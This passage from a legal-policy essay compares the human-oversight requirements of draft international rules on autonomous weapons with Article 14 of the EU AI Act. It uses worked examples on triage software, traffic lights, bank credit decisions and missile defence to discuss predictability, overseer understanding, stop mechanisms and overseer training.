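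Article 14 does not require high-risk AI systems to be predictable. Under paragraph 4(a), in the European Commission's current text, the overseer must be able to monitor the system to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This wording implies that the system will sometimes surprise the overseer, who must then be able to respond. The December weapons draft, by contrast, forbids people to use a weapon if they cannot foresee its effects.

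The difference is partly reasonable, since a hospital can often recheck scans that a system has misread, and nobody can recheck a missile strike.

The same paragraph does require that the overseer be able to understand the system's relevant limitations. Suppose Systems A and B are reading 1,000 scans, and all of A's errors now come from 100 scans made on one old machine. A radiologist who knows this can recheck those 100 scans. Article 14 therefore works better with a predictable system, because the overseer can use knowledge of the system's limitations to find its errors. But nothing in the article counts System B's randomness against it. A regulator might argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system when nothing indicates which of its outputs are wrong. The provider would reply that System B makes fewer errors than System A, and that Article 14 does not specify what share of errors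 an overseer must be able to catch.

The nearest substitutes are in three other articles, all of which place their duties on the provider.

| Article | What the provider must do | Result for System A | Result for System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | Good tests reveal the problem with the old machine | Tests reveal an error rate of 2 per cent |
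| 13, instructions for use | State the expected accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | The deployer learns about the old machine | The deployer learns little beyond the error rate |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Achieve an appropriate level of both, and consistent performance throughout the system's life | The provider may have to fix the problem | The system does better on accuracy |

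Article 9 comes closest to the weapons rule because it requires anticipating what could go wrong. But its thresholds are probabilistic, so a provider can meet them by showing how a system performs across many cases, whereas the weapons rule concerns the effects of an attack "in the circumstances" of the weapon's use. A provider can know that System B will misread about 20 scans in every 1,000 even if no one can tell whether it has misread a particular patient's scan.

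Article 15 requires consistent performance, but it is about accuracy and reliability. System B performs very consistently. It makes about the same proportion of errors on every machine and at every time of day, which makes the errors hard to find.

Article 13 matters most to the overseer because it requires providers to pass on what they have learned. Without the instructions, the radiologist is like the person who checks System A's pictures at random and catches 5 errors out of 50. How much explanation of individual outputs an overseer also needs is a separate question.

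### Systems that learn in use

Knowledge of a system's weak points goes out of date if the system keeps learning after deployment. A weapon trained on pictures of tanks before a mission and then left unchanged will respond to the same picture in the same way throughout the mission, but its responses may change if it adjusts itself during the mission.

The December draft addressed predictability with a measure against weapons that significantly change their own mission parameters. Acheson reports that the word "significantly" worried some participants in the January consultation. In September the chair switched to "material" across the draft because he found words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous.

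This measure does not ban learning, and it leaves a gap because the draft does not define "mission parameters". A weapon could keep to its area, time limit and assigned type of target while learning gradually changed what it recognised as a tank. The measure covers that change, if it is large enough, only when the stored target profile counts as a mission parameter. If the profile does not count, the measure does not cover the kind of learning most likely to surprise a commander.

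A separate clause asked states to review later modifications to a weapon that significantly change its anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. New Zealand pointed out that a state may need a review to find out whether a change is significant enough to require one. The United States wanted a narrower clause, covering changes that could make every use of the weapon unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Russia opposed the clause because it thought the general duty of legal review already covered such modifications.

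Testing before use is also less informative for systems that change. Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can only give indications of how simpler, deterministic weapons, which always respond to the same input in the same way, will behave. Türkiye is right that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems, but this is at least as good a reason to restrict learning during a mission as to relax the predictability requirement.

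The AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning but regulates the consequences. Article 15 addresses one consequence, feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if caseworkers investigated only the households that a fraud model flagged, they would find new fraud only among those kinds of household. A model that learned from these results would then flag similar households even more often. The provider must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain.

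Second, the provider can determine changes to the system in advance. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them at the first assessment. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe these changes. The provider therefore has to predict, at least in outline, how its system will develop. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring predictability, and it is broader than the weapons measure in one respect, because it covers the system's performance as well as its settings.

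A system can become harder to oversee even when its accuracy improves within the range its provider documented. Suppose the provider of System A plans to retrain it every month and documents that its accuracy will stay between 94 and 98 per cent. At first, accuracy is 95 per cent, and all 50 errors in 1,000 scans are among the 100 scans from the old machine. The radiologist rechecks those 100 scans and catches every error. After half a year, accuracy has risen to 97 per cent, but the 30 remaining errors are spread evenly over all 1,000 scans. The radiologist still rechecks only the scans from the old machine, and so catches about 3 errors and misses 27. Because accuracy stayed within the documented range, the provider probably needs no new assessment.

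### Dropped, or handed to the engineer

There is a good case for having the provider predict how a system will behave. An engineer with thousands of test results can find a pattern that a radiologist who sees a few dozen scans a day would take months to notice. Military users depend on developers for the same reason, and a commander cannot discover by intuition that a weapon confuses grain dryers with radars.

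The two requirements differ in content as well as in who must meet them. The weapons rule concerns whether the people using a weapon can foresee its effects on a particular occasion, whereas the provider's duties under the Act concern foreseeable risks, average performance and planned changes. A provider that replaced System A with System B could report better accuracy under Article 15, even though the radiologist who checks 100 scans would go from missing no errors to missing 18.

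Article 14 leaves out predictability, and the Act as a whole requires it only in a weaker form, because what has to be predicted has changed. The requirement would be less weak if regulators read Articles 9 and 13 together strictly. The instructions must mention known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, but a provider that never breaks down its test results by machine, time of day or type of patient will know of very few. Regulators could treat that as a failure to identify foreseeable risks. Providers would then have to find out where errors cluster and tell the overseer.

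## What the human must understand

An overseer who knows which kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong must still recognise when a particular case is likely to be one of them. Rules on human control can therefore address the overseer's understanding of three things: how the system calculates an output from its inputs, what it can and cannot do, and the situation in which it is acting.

People often understand one of these without the others. The engineer who trained a hospital's triage software understands its calculations but has never met the patients. A nurse who has used it for a year may have noticed that it underrates the urgency of elderly patients, without knowing why. A patient's daughter knows that her father fell downstairs yesterday but nothing about the software.

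| Object of understanding | December 2025 weapons draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works inside | Not required | Not expressly required, though a recital points that way |
| What it can and cannot do | Required of operators and the chain of command (parts IV and V) | The overseer must be able to understand it (Article 14(4)(a)), with help from the instructions (Article 13) |
| The situation in which it is acting | Required indirectly, through the legal assessment of an attack (part III) | Not expressly required |

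### What the weapons draft requires

Under Part IV of the draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. They should do this by testing the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and by providing guidance, training and instructions for its operators and the chain of command. Part V adds understandable interfaces to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended attacks.

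Part IV presents these measures as advice, which states should follow "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted to delete that phrase so that the measures could become the basis for legal rules. Under the draft, a state that deploys an operator who does not understand the weapon disregards a recommendation, but it breaks the law only if it also breaches an existing duty, for instance by attacking civilians indiscriminately.

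The draft does not require anyone to understand the weapon's inner workings. The explainability requirement of July 2026, which the Group later dropped, came closer, since the ICRC took it to cover the weapon's "operation and functioning". According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record before the adoption that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Few operators could use source code, but a lawyer reviewing an imported weapon may well need to know what the training pictures showed.

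Even capabilities and limitations can be hard to identify in the networked weapons that EJIL: Talk! describes, because the weaknesses change with the combination of sensors in use. A camera may fail in fog, while a radar works there but cannot distinguish a truck from a bus. An operator trained on every component might still not know the limits of a particular combination.

### An operator who knows the weapon but not the village

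Suppose an operator has passed every course on a weapon that searches for pickup trucks with mounted machine guns. She knows that it sometimes mistakes irrigation pipes on a truck for a gun barrel, and that its warhead can kill anyone within 30 metres. But her unit arrived only yesterday, so she does not know that farmers will be bringing pipes to the weekly village market today.

Her training meets the recommendations in parts IV and V, but the attack conflicts with part III, which bans using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Under part III, a human should also make a legal assessment, particularly of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and nobody can do that properly here without knowing about the market.

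Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. This requires less than ICRAC wanted in 2014, which was a complete picture of the target area. But it may be feasible to watch the area from the air for an hour, and that would have revealed the market stalls.

The operator need not know all this herself. On Horowitz and Scharre's account, a pilot may rely on the people who chose the target, and here the commander may know about the market. But there is a problem if the commander knows about the farmers, the operator knows about the pipes, and they don't share what they know. The draft's measure on anticipating effects partly addresses this. It applies to "those responsible for their use", and because a weapon's effects depend on both the machine and the place, someone responsible has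 to combine the two pieces of knowledge.

An interface that is easy to understand might not help an operator notice the weapon's mistakes. If she sees a village only through the weapon's camera, and the display labels a farmer's truck "armed vehicle", the label is clear but wrong. She needs another source, such as a report from a patrol, to check it.

### What the overseer must be able to understand

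In the European Commission's current text, Article 14(4)(a) requires that overseers be enabled "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. Under point (c), they must also be able to interpret its output correctly. The provider must make this understanding possible, but is not in breach if, for example, a doctor never reads the manual. The hospital is responsible for ensuring that the doctor is competent and trained.

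The weapons text moved in the same direction in September 2026, when its wording changed to "can be understood". A state could now argue that it has met this element if the weapon can be understood, even if the operator does not understand it. Other measures may still require training.

Interpreting an output such as a triage score means knowing what it means for the patient, which is different from explaining why the software produced it. Suppose the software gives a high score to 90 per cent of the patients who need a doctor at once, and wrongly to 10 per cent of everyone else. If 20 of 1,000 patients need a doctor at once, the software gives a high score to 18 of them and to 98 of the other 980. A patient with a high score therefore has about a 16 per cent chance of needing a doctor at once (18 ÷ 116). A doctor who takes 90 per cent to be this patient's risk has misinterpreted the score,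 even if the doctor knows exactly how the software calculated it.

The doctor needs to know how common such emergencies are among the hospital's patients. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to include, "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output. When appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data and describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, these duties start on the same dates as those in Article 14.

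Article 13 requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems will have no such ability.

The instructions also go to the deployer, here the hospital, and may end up in its purchasing department. The weapons draft more directly names operators and the chain of command as the people who need guidance. Under the Act, the interface can provide some of this information, since Article 14(1) includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools" in the provider's design duty. A doctor on a busy night would not read the manual but would see a note beside each high score that about one such patient in six needs a doctor at once. Neither the Act nor the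 weapons draft specifies what an interface must show.

AESIA, the Spanish regulator, says that interfaces for overseeing AI are usually still at an early stage of development. It wants them to address each group of users in terms that group understands. Physicians who oversee an insulin pump would learn in medical terms whether the doses are having the right effect, while technicians would get the technical details. A family whose application for social aid was rejected would get a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the system to approve it.

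AESIA also thinks that overseeing any software requires knowing how it is designed and built, and that overseers should understand a system's capabilities and limitations in detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* gives this some support, since it mentions concerns about opacity and provides that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. But recitals create no duties of their own, and "how the system works" can equally refer to its behaviour or its calculations. The legislature also replaced "fully understand" with "properly understand" and added the word "relevant", which fits poorly with AESIA's demand for detail. AESIA's separate treatment of physicians and technicians is more useful, because a technician may need to know how the system is built and a physician usually does not.

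The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities in paragraph 4. "Appropriate" means that the provider can fit the help to the system. If a benefits tool sorts claims with six yes-or-no questions, a caseworker can follow it on paper and needs no interpretation tool, but a fraud model with thousands of variables probably requires one. "Proportionate" means that the effort should match the stakes, so a provider should do more for a triage system than for one whose mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

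The qualifier is better read as affecting how much understanding the overseer needs and how the provider supports it, but not whether oversight must be effective. Paragraph 4 implements paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight and contains no such qualifier. On a looser reading, a provider might use the qualifier as an excuse, arguing that explaining the system's limits properly would be disproportionate because its customers have no time to read about them.

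### A doctor who has read the manual but not seen the patient

Annex III lists triage systems for emergency patients as high-risk. Suppose the manual for one such system warns that its scores are too low for people on beta blockers, because it relies heavily on the pulse, which these drugs slow. The doctor on duty remembers the warning well but works from an office in another building. A 74-year-old man arrives bleeding internally after a fall. He takes a beta blocker, but nobody has entered it in his record, and the software gives him a low score.

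Out of every 1,000 patients, 884 get a low score, and only 2 of those 884 need a doctor at once. The doctor correctly takes a man's low score to mean a risk of roughly 1 in 440 and lets him wait. A nurse at his bedside would have seen that he was pale and sweating.

The provider seems to have done what points (a) and (c) require. The doctor understood the software's limitations and interpreted the score correctly. Under point (d) the doctor could also have overridden it, but had no reason to. Nothing in Article 14 expressly requires the overseer to know the facts of the individual case. (The rule on biometric matches in paragraph 5 comes closest, because two people must verify a particular identification.)

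A lawyer could try to derive such a requirement from Article 14. The power to disregard an output "in any particular situation" is of little use to someone who knows nothing about the situation, and oversight is hardly effective if the overseer misses a man bleeding in the waiting room. This argument is good but limited, because Article 14 places its duties on a provider that will never meet the patient. A regulator could reasonably expect the provider to make missing facts visible. For example, the software could be designed not to calculate a score until someone has filled in the patient's medication, or to display a warning that the field is empty.

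AESIA's guide assumes more. In one of its examples, a faulty device misreads a patient's blood values, the software proposes the wrong dose of insulin, and the patient is harmed because no doctor checked the prescription. But a doctor who sees only the false reading and the proposed dose may find that the dose fits the reading. To catch the error, the doctor would need to repeat the blood test or examine the patient.

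Other rules may fill the gap. Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for the relevance of the input data, as far as it controls them, and medical law may require the doctor to examine the patient. The omission also has a reason, since the Act covers systems as different as triage software and the safety components of lifts, and lifts involve no case files. Article 14 keeps the requirement to understand capacities and limitations, with comparable force, but has no express counterpart to the requirement to know the situation, on which the lawfulness of an attack depends. That second requirement therefore counts as dropped.

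### Whether functional understanding is enough

Both texts require something close to what Stop Killer Robots calls "functional understanding", which means knowing what a system does and where it fails, without necessarily knowing how it computes. A critic could object that this is too little when the model is opaque, because a manual can list only the limitations that somebody has found. Suppose developers train a weapon on pictures of armed trucks, nearly all on muddy tracks, and of civilian trucks, nearly all on tarmac. The software learns to tell them apart by the mud. It classifies 97 per cent of similar test pictures correctly, so the manual reports high accuracy and omits the reliance on mud, which nobody has noticed. An operator who knows the manual by heart would still not know that the weapon may mistake civilian trucks for armed ones in a village with muddy roads.

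The usual reply is that pilots and gunners do not know the internals of their equipment either. A pilot cannot recite the flight computer's code. A gunner may know little about propellant chemistry, but has tables that give the range for each charge and angle, with corrections for wind and temperature. A rule that required knowledge of the internals would disqualify most soldiers and doctors. It would not help with the muddy tracks either, because an operator could examine the model's millions of numerical weights without finding the problem.

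The reply is right about operators, but the comparison with guns makes image-recognition software seem more predictable than it is. A gun's designers understand its internals, and its behaviour is regular. A slightly larger charge sends the shell slightly further, so testers can safely estimate results between the shots they have measured. Image-recognition software may change its answer because of a detail that no person would think relevant, so good results on one set of pictures are weaker evidence of how it will perform on the next.

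Developers can look for such details without examining the model's internals. They can edit the pictures to show the same trucks on tarmac and check whether the software's answer changes. This uses AESIA's counterfactual explanations as a test. If the answer changes, developers can add a warning about mud to the manual, which improves the operator's functional understanding. If nobody has run such tests for unpaved roads, the operator does not understand the weapon well enough to use it there, even if she has read the manual carefully.

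## Intervening, stopping and deactivating

An overseer who sees that a system is about to make a mistake needs a way to prevent it. Interventions range from ignoring one recommendation to scrapping the system, and the weapons texts and the AI Act cover different parts of that range.

### Four powers

Suppose a city uses AI software to time the traffic lights at a busy junction. The people in charge could have four powers over it:

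- **Not using it.** On the day of a marathon, the traffic manager leaves the software off and sends police officers to direct the traffic.
- **Overriding or reversing one output.** The software gives a side street a long green light, and the operator cuts it short to let an ambulance through on the main road.
- **Interrupting it.** The lights begin to change erratically, and the operator stops the software until an engineer has found the fault.
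- **Disabling it for good.** The engineer cannot repair the fault, and the city removes the software.

Under point (d) of Article 14(4) in the European Commission's text, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system and to "disregard, override or reverse" a single output. The three verbs differ mainly in timing. A doctor disregards a recommended dose by prescribing another, and a traffic operator overrides a green light while it is showing. A bank reverses an output after it has taken effect, for example by granting a loan that its software refused last week.

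Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation "or" interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. A provider might argue that it only has to offer one of these, but that would be a poor reading for the traffic lights, because an operator who can adjust single lights but not stop the software cannot deal with an erratic fault. Closing the window may be enough for a program that scores one application at a time and does nothing in between.

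Article 14 does not give the overseer the power to permanently disable a system. This is sensible, since an employee on a night shift should be able to stop the traffic software but not delete it. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and public authorities can order similar steps.

### Halting in a safe state

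The stop procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state", because stopping can itself be dangerous. If the stop button cut the power at the junction, every light would go dark during rush hour. If it froze the lights, one street would have a permanent green and drivers on the other would eventually cross on red. A safer procedure would show red in all directions for a few seconds, so that the junction clears, and then switch the lights to a fixed timetable that works without the AI.

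The provider has to work out the safe state before selling the system, and that state may not be safe in every situation. A fixed timetable for traffic lights is adequate on an ordinary day but could trap people fleeing a wildfire. In a wildfire, the operator would need to control the lights by hand after stopping the software.

Office software also needs a safe state to stop in. If a benefits agency's fraud model has to clear every payment, stopping the model delays them all. The agency could instead let payments go out unchecked while the model is off, and risk paying some fraudulent claims. Article 14(2) supports letting the payments go out, because oversight is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and that aim applies more clearly to a family that would miss its rent than to the agency's budget.

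Once a missile is in the air, it may have no safe state. If its engine and guidance shut down, it still falls somewhere, perhaps with a live warhead. A drone with enough fuel can circle or fly home. To make a weapon that people can stop safely, designers therefore have to plan what it does after a stop command.

### Deactivation in the weapons texts

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS calls for timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The CCW's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, already defines the last three terms. A "self-destruction" mechanism destroys the munition, and a "self-neutralization" mechanism makes it inoperable. A munition self-deactivates when an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

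The mines protocol also sets time limits and failure rates, which the draft on autonomous weapons does not. At most 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Because of the "and/or", a state can follow the draft without giving anyone a way to switch the weapon off. For example, a drone with no radio link might search for armoured vehicles for 40 minutes, after which its battery dies and its fuse becomes inert. If a school bus stops beside one of those vehicles in the tenth minute, nobody can call the drone off, although the inert fuse would protect a child who found the wreck a month later. Unlike a switch operated by a person, automatic deactivation still works if the enemy jams the radio or kills the operator.

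China wanted a looser measure. On 1 September 2026 its delegate pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, according to the United Nations transcript. China proposed that developers incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed, which would let developers decide whether a weapon needs them instead of applying the measure to every weapon. Automatic deactivation is a strong safeguard, because the weapon never operates beyond human reach. But an enemy could defeat such a weapon with a jammer, so many armies would not want one. The ICRC, which opposed loosening the list, pointed out that the measure requires only that users can deactivate a weapon, not that they do.

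US policy also allows a weapon to end an engagement automatically. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, testing must show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. The 2023 version added that the geographic area must also be consistent with those intentions. A weapon that cannot meet these requirements must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

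The directive sets stricter requirements for weapons it classes as operator-supervised. Their design must let operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions. If such a weapon defends crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks and does not target people, it is exempt from the special senior review that most other autonomous weapons need. Giving operators the power to stop a weapon can therefore make approval easier, but the directive does not require that power for every autonomous weapon.

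A weapons network is harder to stop than a single missile. In the networks that EJIL: Talk! describes, the part that carries out an engagement may change with the circumstances. If an operator switches off one launcher, another may take over the target, so the switch would have to stop the whole engagement, not just one piece of equipment.

A different paragraph of the December draft dealt with disabling weapons permanently. It would have barred states from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. States could have kept a few for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them once they were no longer needed. The chair's revised draft of 3 September 2026 omitted this paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Cuba was troubled by the deletion, Chile put its concern on record, and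 the Philippines regretted it but understood the reasons. Most of that week's argument about stopping weapons concerned attacks already under way.

### "Throughout the operation of the system"

Humanitarian law already requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive (Additional Protocol I, Article 57(2)(b)). An artillery shell lands within a minute or two, so there is little time for new information to emerge. A weapon that spends an hour searching for a target leaves much more time for the situation to change, but the attacker can act on new information only if they can still communicate with the weapon.

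Ireland's proposal addressed this problem by having people keep the ability to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Panama, Colombia and Pakistan supported it and Denmark found it particularly promising, but Israel had serious concerns about it.

Singapore objected with a hypothetical case from air defence. Its delegate said that incoming threats may arrive within seconds, and that a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully in so short a time. Singapore offered to help find other wording. Finland objected more generally that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. It did not want a text that might require an operator to be able to intervene after that point. If the Group went ahead with Ireland's proposal, Finland preferred to delete the last six words.

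Finland added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort an attack at any point. This is useful when circumstances change in a way the sensors can detect, such as a bus driving up to the target, but less useful when the weapon has chosen the wrong target. Software that has mistaken a grain dryer for a radar will probably keep classifying it as a radar until impact, and only someone with other information could correct the mistake.

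Norway proposed wording that would preserve the capacity to act on a judgment "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". This is better than Ireland's wording because it ties the capacity to the duty in Article 57. It would prohibit sending a weapon into a town where the facts may change if no one could intervene for an hour, but it would not require an operator to closely supervise every interception.

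The adopted elements seem to contain less than either proposal did. The chair's summary for the preparatory meeting in the United Nations transcript does not mention a capacity that lasts throughout the operation.

It is less clear whether the Group kept the deactivation measure. On 1 September it was point (d) in the list of measures. Three days later, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye connected point (d) with mission parameters, so the Group had at least rearranged the list. Human Rights Watch does not include deactivation among the deletions it criticises, which is slight evidence that the measure remained elsewhere in the list.

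### Thirty seconds for one missile

An example with invented figures shows the extent of Singapore's objection. A ship's radar detects a missile 21 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 700 metres per second. The missile will hit in 30 seconds (21,000 ÷ 700).

| Step | Time needed | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | – | 30 seconds |
| Identifying the object as a hostile missile | 8 seconds | 22 seconds |
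| Launching an interceptor and reaching the missile | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Margin to keep debris away from the ship | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

An officer therefore has seven seconds to decide, which is enough to press a button but not to investigate much. If ten such missiles arrive together, the officer has 0.7 seconds for each. If the radar detects a single missile only at 14 kilometres, the ship has 20 seconds to respond but needs 23, not counting any time for a decision.

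The button's design also determines what happens if the operator does nothing. Baum and Laux discuss a well-known scale of automation on which, at level 5, a computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. If the officer on the ship freezes, a level 5 system lets the missile through and a level 6 system launches the interceptor. The crew has good reason to prefer level 6, although a level 6 system can also launch by mistake without anyone's approval.

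So Singapore is right that the power to override a single interception may be of very little use. The crew's other powers are more useful. The captain decides whether to activate the system, in which directions it may fire and at what kinds of object. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a car's emergency brake. It acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, but people can adjust its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how it performs. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement.

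The power to interrupt also remains useful. If the system starts firing at friendly helicopters, the officer can stop it with one decision, without assessing each interception. This helps explain the American rule for ship defences, under which operators must be able to end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if they cannot judge every shot. The point after which an attack can no longer be stopped depends partly on design. An interceptor that takes 12 seconds to launch and arrive leaves some time for a command to destroy it in flight, if it was built with a radio link.

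The objection is weaker for slower objects. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second would take 84 seconds to cover the same 21 kilometres. With the other times unchanged, the officer would have 61 seconds, long enough to check a flight schedule or try to contact the pilot. That may be enough time to prevent the crew from shooting down the airliner, which is among the worst mistakes an air-defence crew can make. The crew can measure an object's speed before knowing what it is, so the ship's rules could require an officer's approval for slow targets and allow only a veto for fast ones.

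Outside air defence, operators often have even more time to intervene. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes 100 seconds to reach a truck it finds three kilometres away. The main obstacle to intervention is then likely to be the radio link rather than the speed of human thought.

### 2.9 seconds for one decision

In a second invented case, a bank's software produces 10,000 credit decisions in an eight-hour day, and one overseer is responsible for them. Working without a break, the overseer has about 2.9 seconds for each decision. The software has an override button beside every decision, as Article 14(4)(d) requires.

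If a proper check takes three minutes, the overseer can check 160 decisions a day, or 1.6 per cent of the total. The system lets the overseer override the other 98.4 per cent too, but there is no time to check whether they should be overridden. The right to override is more useful if the overseer can choose the 160 most doubtful cases, and less useful if the overseer misses errors even in those.

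The overseer has less time per decision than the officer facing one missile. The missile's speed and the radar's range limit the officer's time, but the bank sets the overseer's and could allow more by hiring 62 more overseers, making fewer decisions a day or letting some customers wait until the next day. When an employer says there is no time to intervene, the cause is usually its own staffing, so Singapore's argument does not excuse the employer.

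A stop button is more useful here than the 10,000 override buttons. The software makes 1,250 decisions an hour. Suppose a fault appears at ten o'clock and the overseer notices it at noon, after 2,500 decisions. If the bank sends out each decision immediately, 2,500 customers already have an answer, and rechecking their cases at three minutes each will take 125 hours. If the bank holds all decisions until the evening, the overseer can stop the whole batch before any customer receives a faulty decision.

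Baum and Laux also distinguish between review before an output takes effect and review afterwards, regardless of how much time has passed. A person who reviews a batch before release can still change the decisions in it, even hours after the software made them, whereas reviewing last week's logs can only improve later decisions.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

The power to reverse an output is useful only if someone can undo the harm. A bank can grant a loan it wrongly refused, although by then the seller may have found another buyer for the house. But nobody can undo the death of a patient whom triage software ranked too low, or a military strike on a school bus.

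The ability to reverse a system's decisions should not count as sufficient oversight when the harm is permanent. A provider might argue that it is always sufficient, because Article 14(4)(d) lists disregarding, overriding and reversing as alternatives. But oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, and reversing a decision after permanent harm has occurred does not reduce them. The provider of a system that can cause such harm should build in approval or a delay before the output takes effect. Article 14 does not mention irreversible harm, so a regulator would have to reach this result by interpretation.

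Delaying an action does not solve the problem when waiting also causes permanent harm. The ship may be destroyed if the interceptor launches too late, and people on another vessel may die if it launches at the wrong object. A patient may die before anyone approves a triage decision. In such cases, someone has to decide in advance what the system does if nobody intervenes, just as the designers of the traffic software had to decide what the lights do after a stop.

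The weapons texts are less strict about intervention than the Act, even though nobody can undo a mistaken attack. The December draft accepts a weapon that only a timer can stop, whereas Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene and that stopping the system leave it in a safe state. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" soften this requirement, but they do not let an automatic mechanism replace the person. The draft is stricter in one respect, because it requires "timely" deactivation, while Article 14(4) does not specify how quickly the stop button must work. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) probably fills that gap, since oversight would not be effective if the button took an hour to work.

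A practical reason for the difference is that the bank's staff can always reach the computers running its software, while a weapon may be behind enemy lines with its radio jammed. That justifies adding a self-destruct mechanism to a switch operated by a person, but it is a weaker reason to omit the switch from weapons that people could reach.

The Act therefore keeps the ability to intervene and is firmer than the December draft about giving it to a person. Even so, the bank's overseer may hesitate to halt 1,250 decisions an hour without a manager's permission, and the provider cannot build that permission into the software.

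## Competence, training and authority of the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Only the deployer, such as a bank, can give its overseer permission to halt the software. Sterz and colleagues note that the Commission's original proposal mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in a non-binding recital, and that Parliament and the Council both moved them into the articles.

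The Act defines none of the four terms, so they have their ordinary meanings. For a radiologist who oversees software that reads scans, they might mean the following:

- **Competence** is the ability to do the job. She can recognise a tumour that the software has missed.
- **Training** is the instruction that prepares her for it, in radiology and in this software's weaknesses.
- **Authority** is the hospital's permission to act on her own judgement, for example by disregarding a result or switching the software off for the night.
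- **Support** is whatever else she needs from the hospital, such as enough time, a technician to call, and backing if a decision to stop the software proves expensive.

An overseer can have competence, training, authority or support without having the others. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may have had no training on the software, and a trainee may finish the software course and still not recognise a tumour. Either may have a working override button and no permission to use it. The word "necessary" means that how much of each is required depends on the system and its setting, so a hospital has to provide more for triage software than a firm does for a system whose mistakes are easy to correct.

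### The general duty of AI literacy

Article 4 contains a broader and weaker duty concerning AI literacy. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk, and covers everyone who operates or uses the systems on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

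The Digital Omnibus rewrote the AI literacy duty in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints both versions. Companies previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. An inspector could previously ask whether a benefits agency's caseworkers knew enough, but can now ask only what the agency did to help them learn, so an optional online course that few people finish might be enough.

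The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is officially called, justifies the change in its preamble by saying that strict obligations did not suit every type of company and burdened small ones in particular. This reasoning makes sense for a company such as a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The Commission had wanted to go further and move the duty from companies to itself and the member states. Under the final text, the Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives. The preamble suggests drawing on existing frameworks for citizens' digital skills and for AI literacy in schools, but neither is likely to teach a caseworker when a particular fraud model fails.

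The Omnibus did not amend Article 26. The new sentence about guarantees limits only the duty in Article 4, so a hospital could not use it to excuse an untrained radiologist. Article 26(2) is also stricter, because it requires the overseer to have the necessary competence, and offering help in acquiring it is not enough. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. Until December 2027, the weakened Article 4 is therefore the only general rule in the Act on what the overseers of Annex III systems have to learn.

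### How armed forces qualify an operator

American policy ties an operator's training to a particular weapon. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to establish training, doctrine and procedures "applicable to the system in question". The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, and that this training prepares them to exercise appropriate judgment and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action against it.

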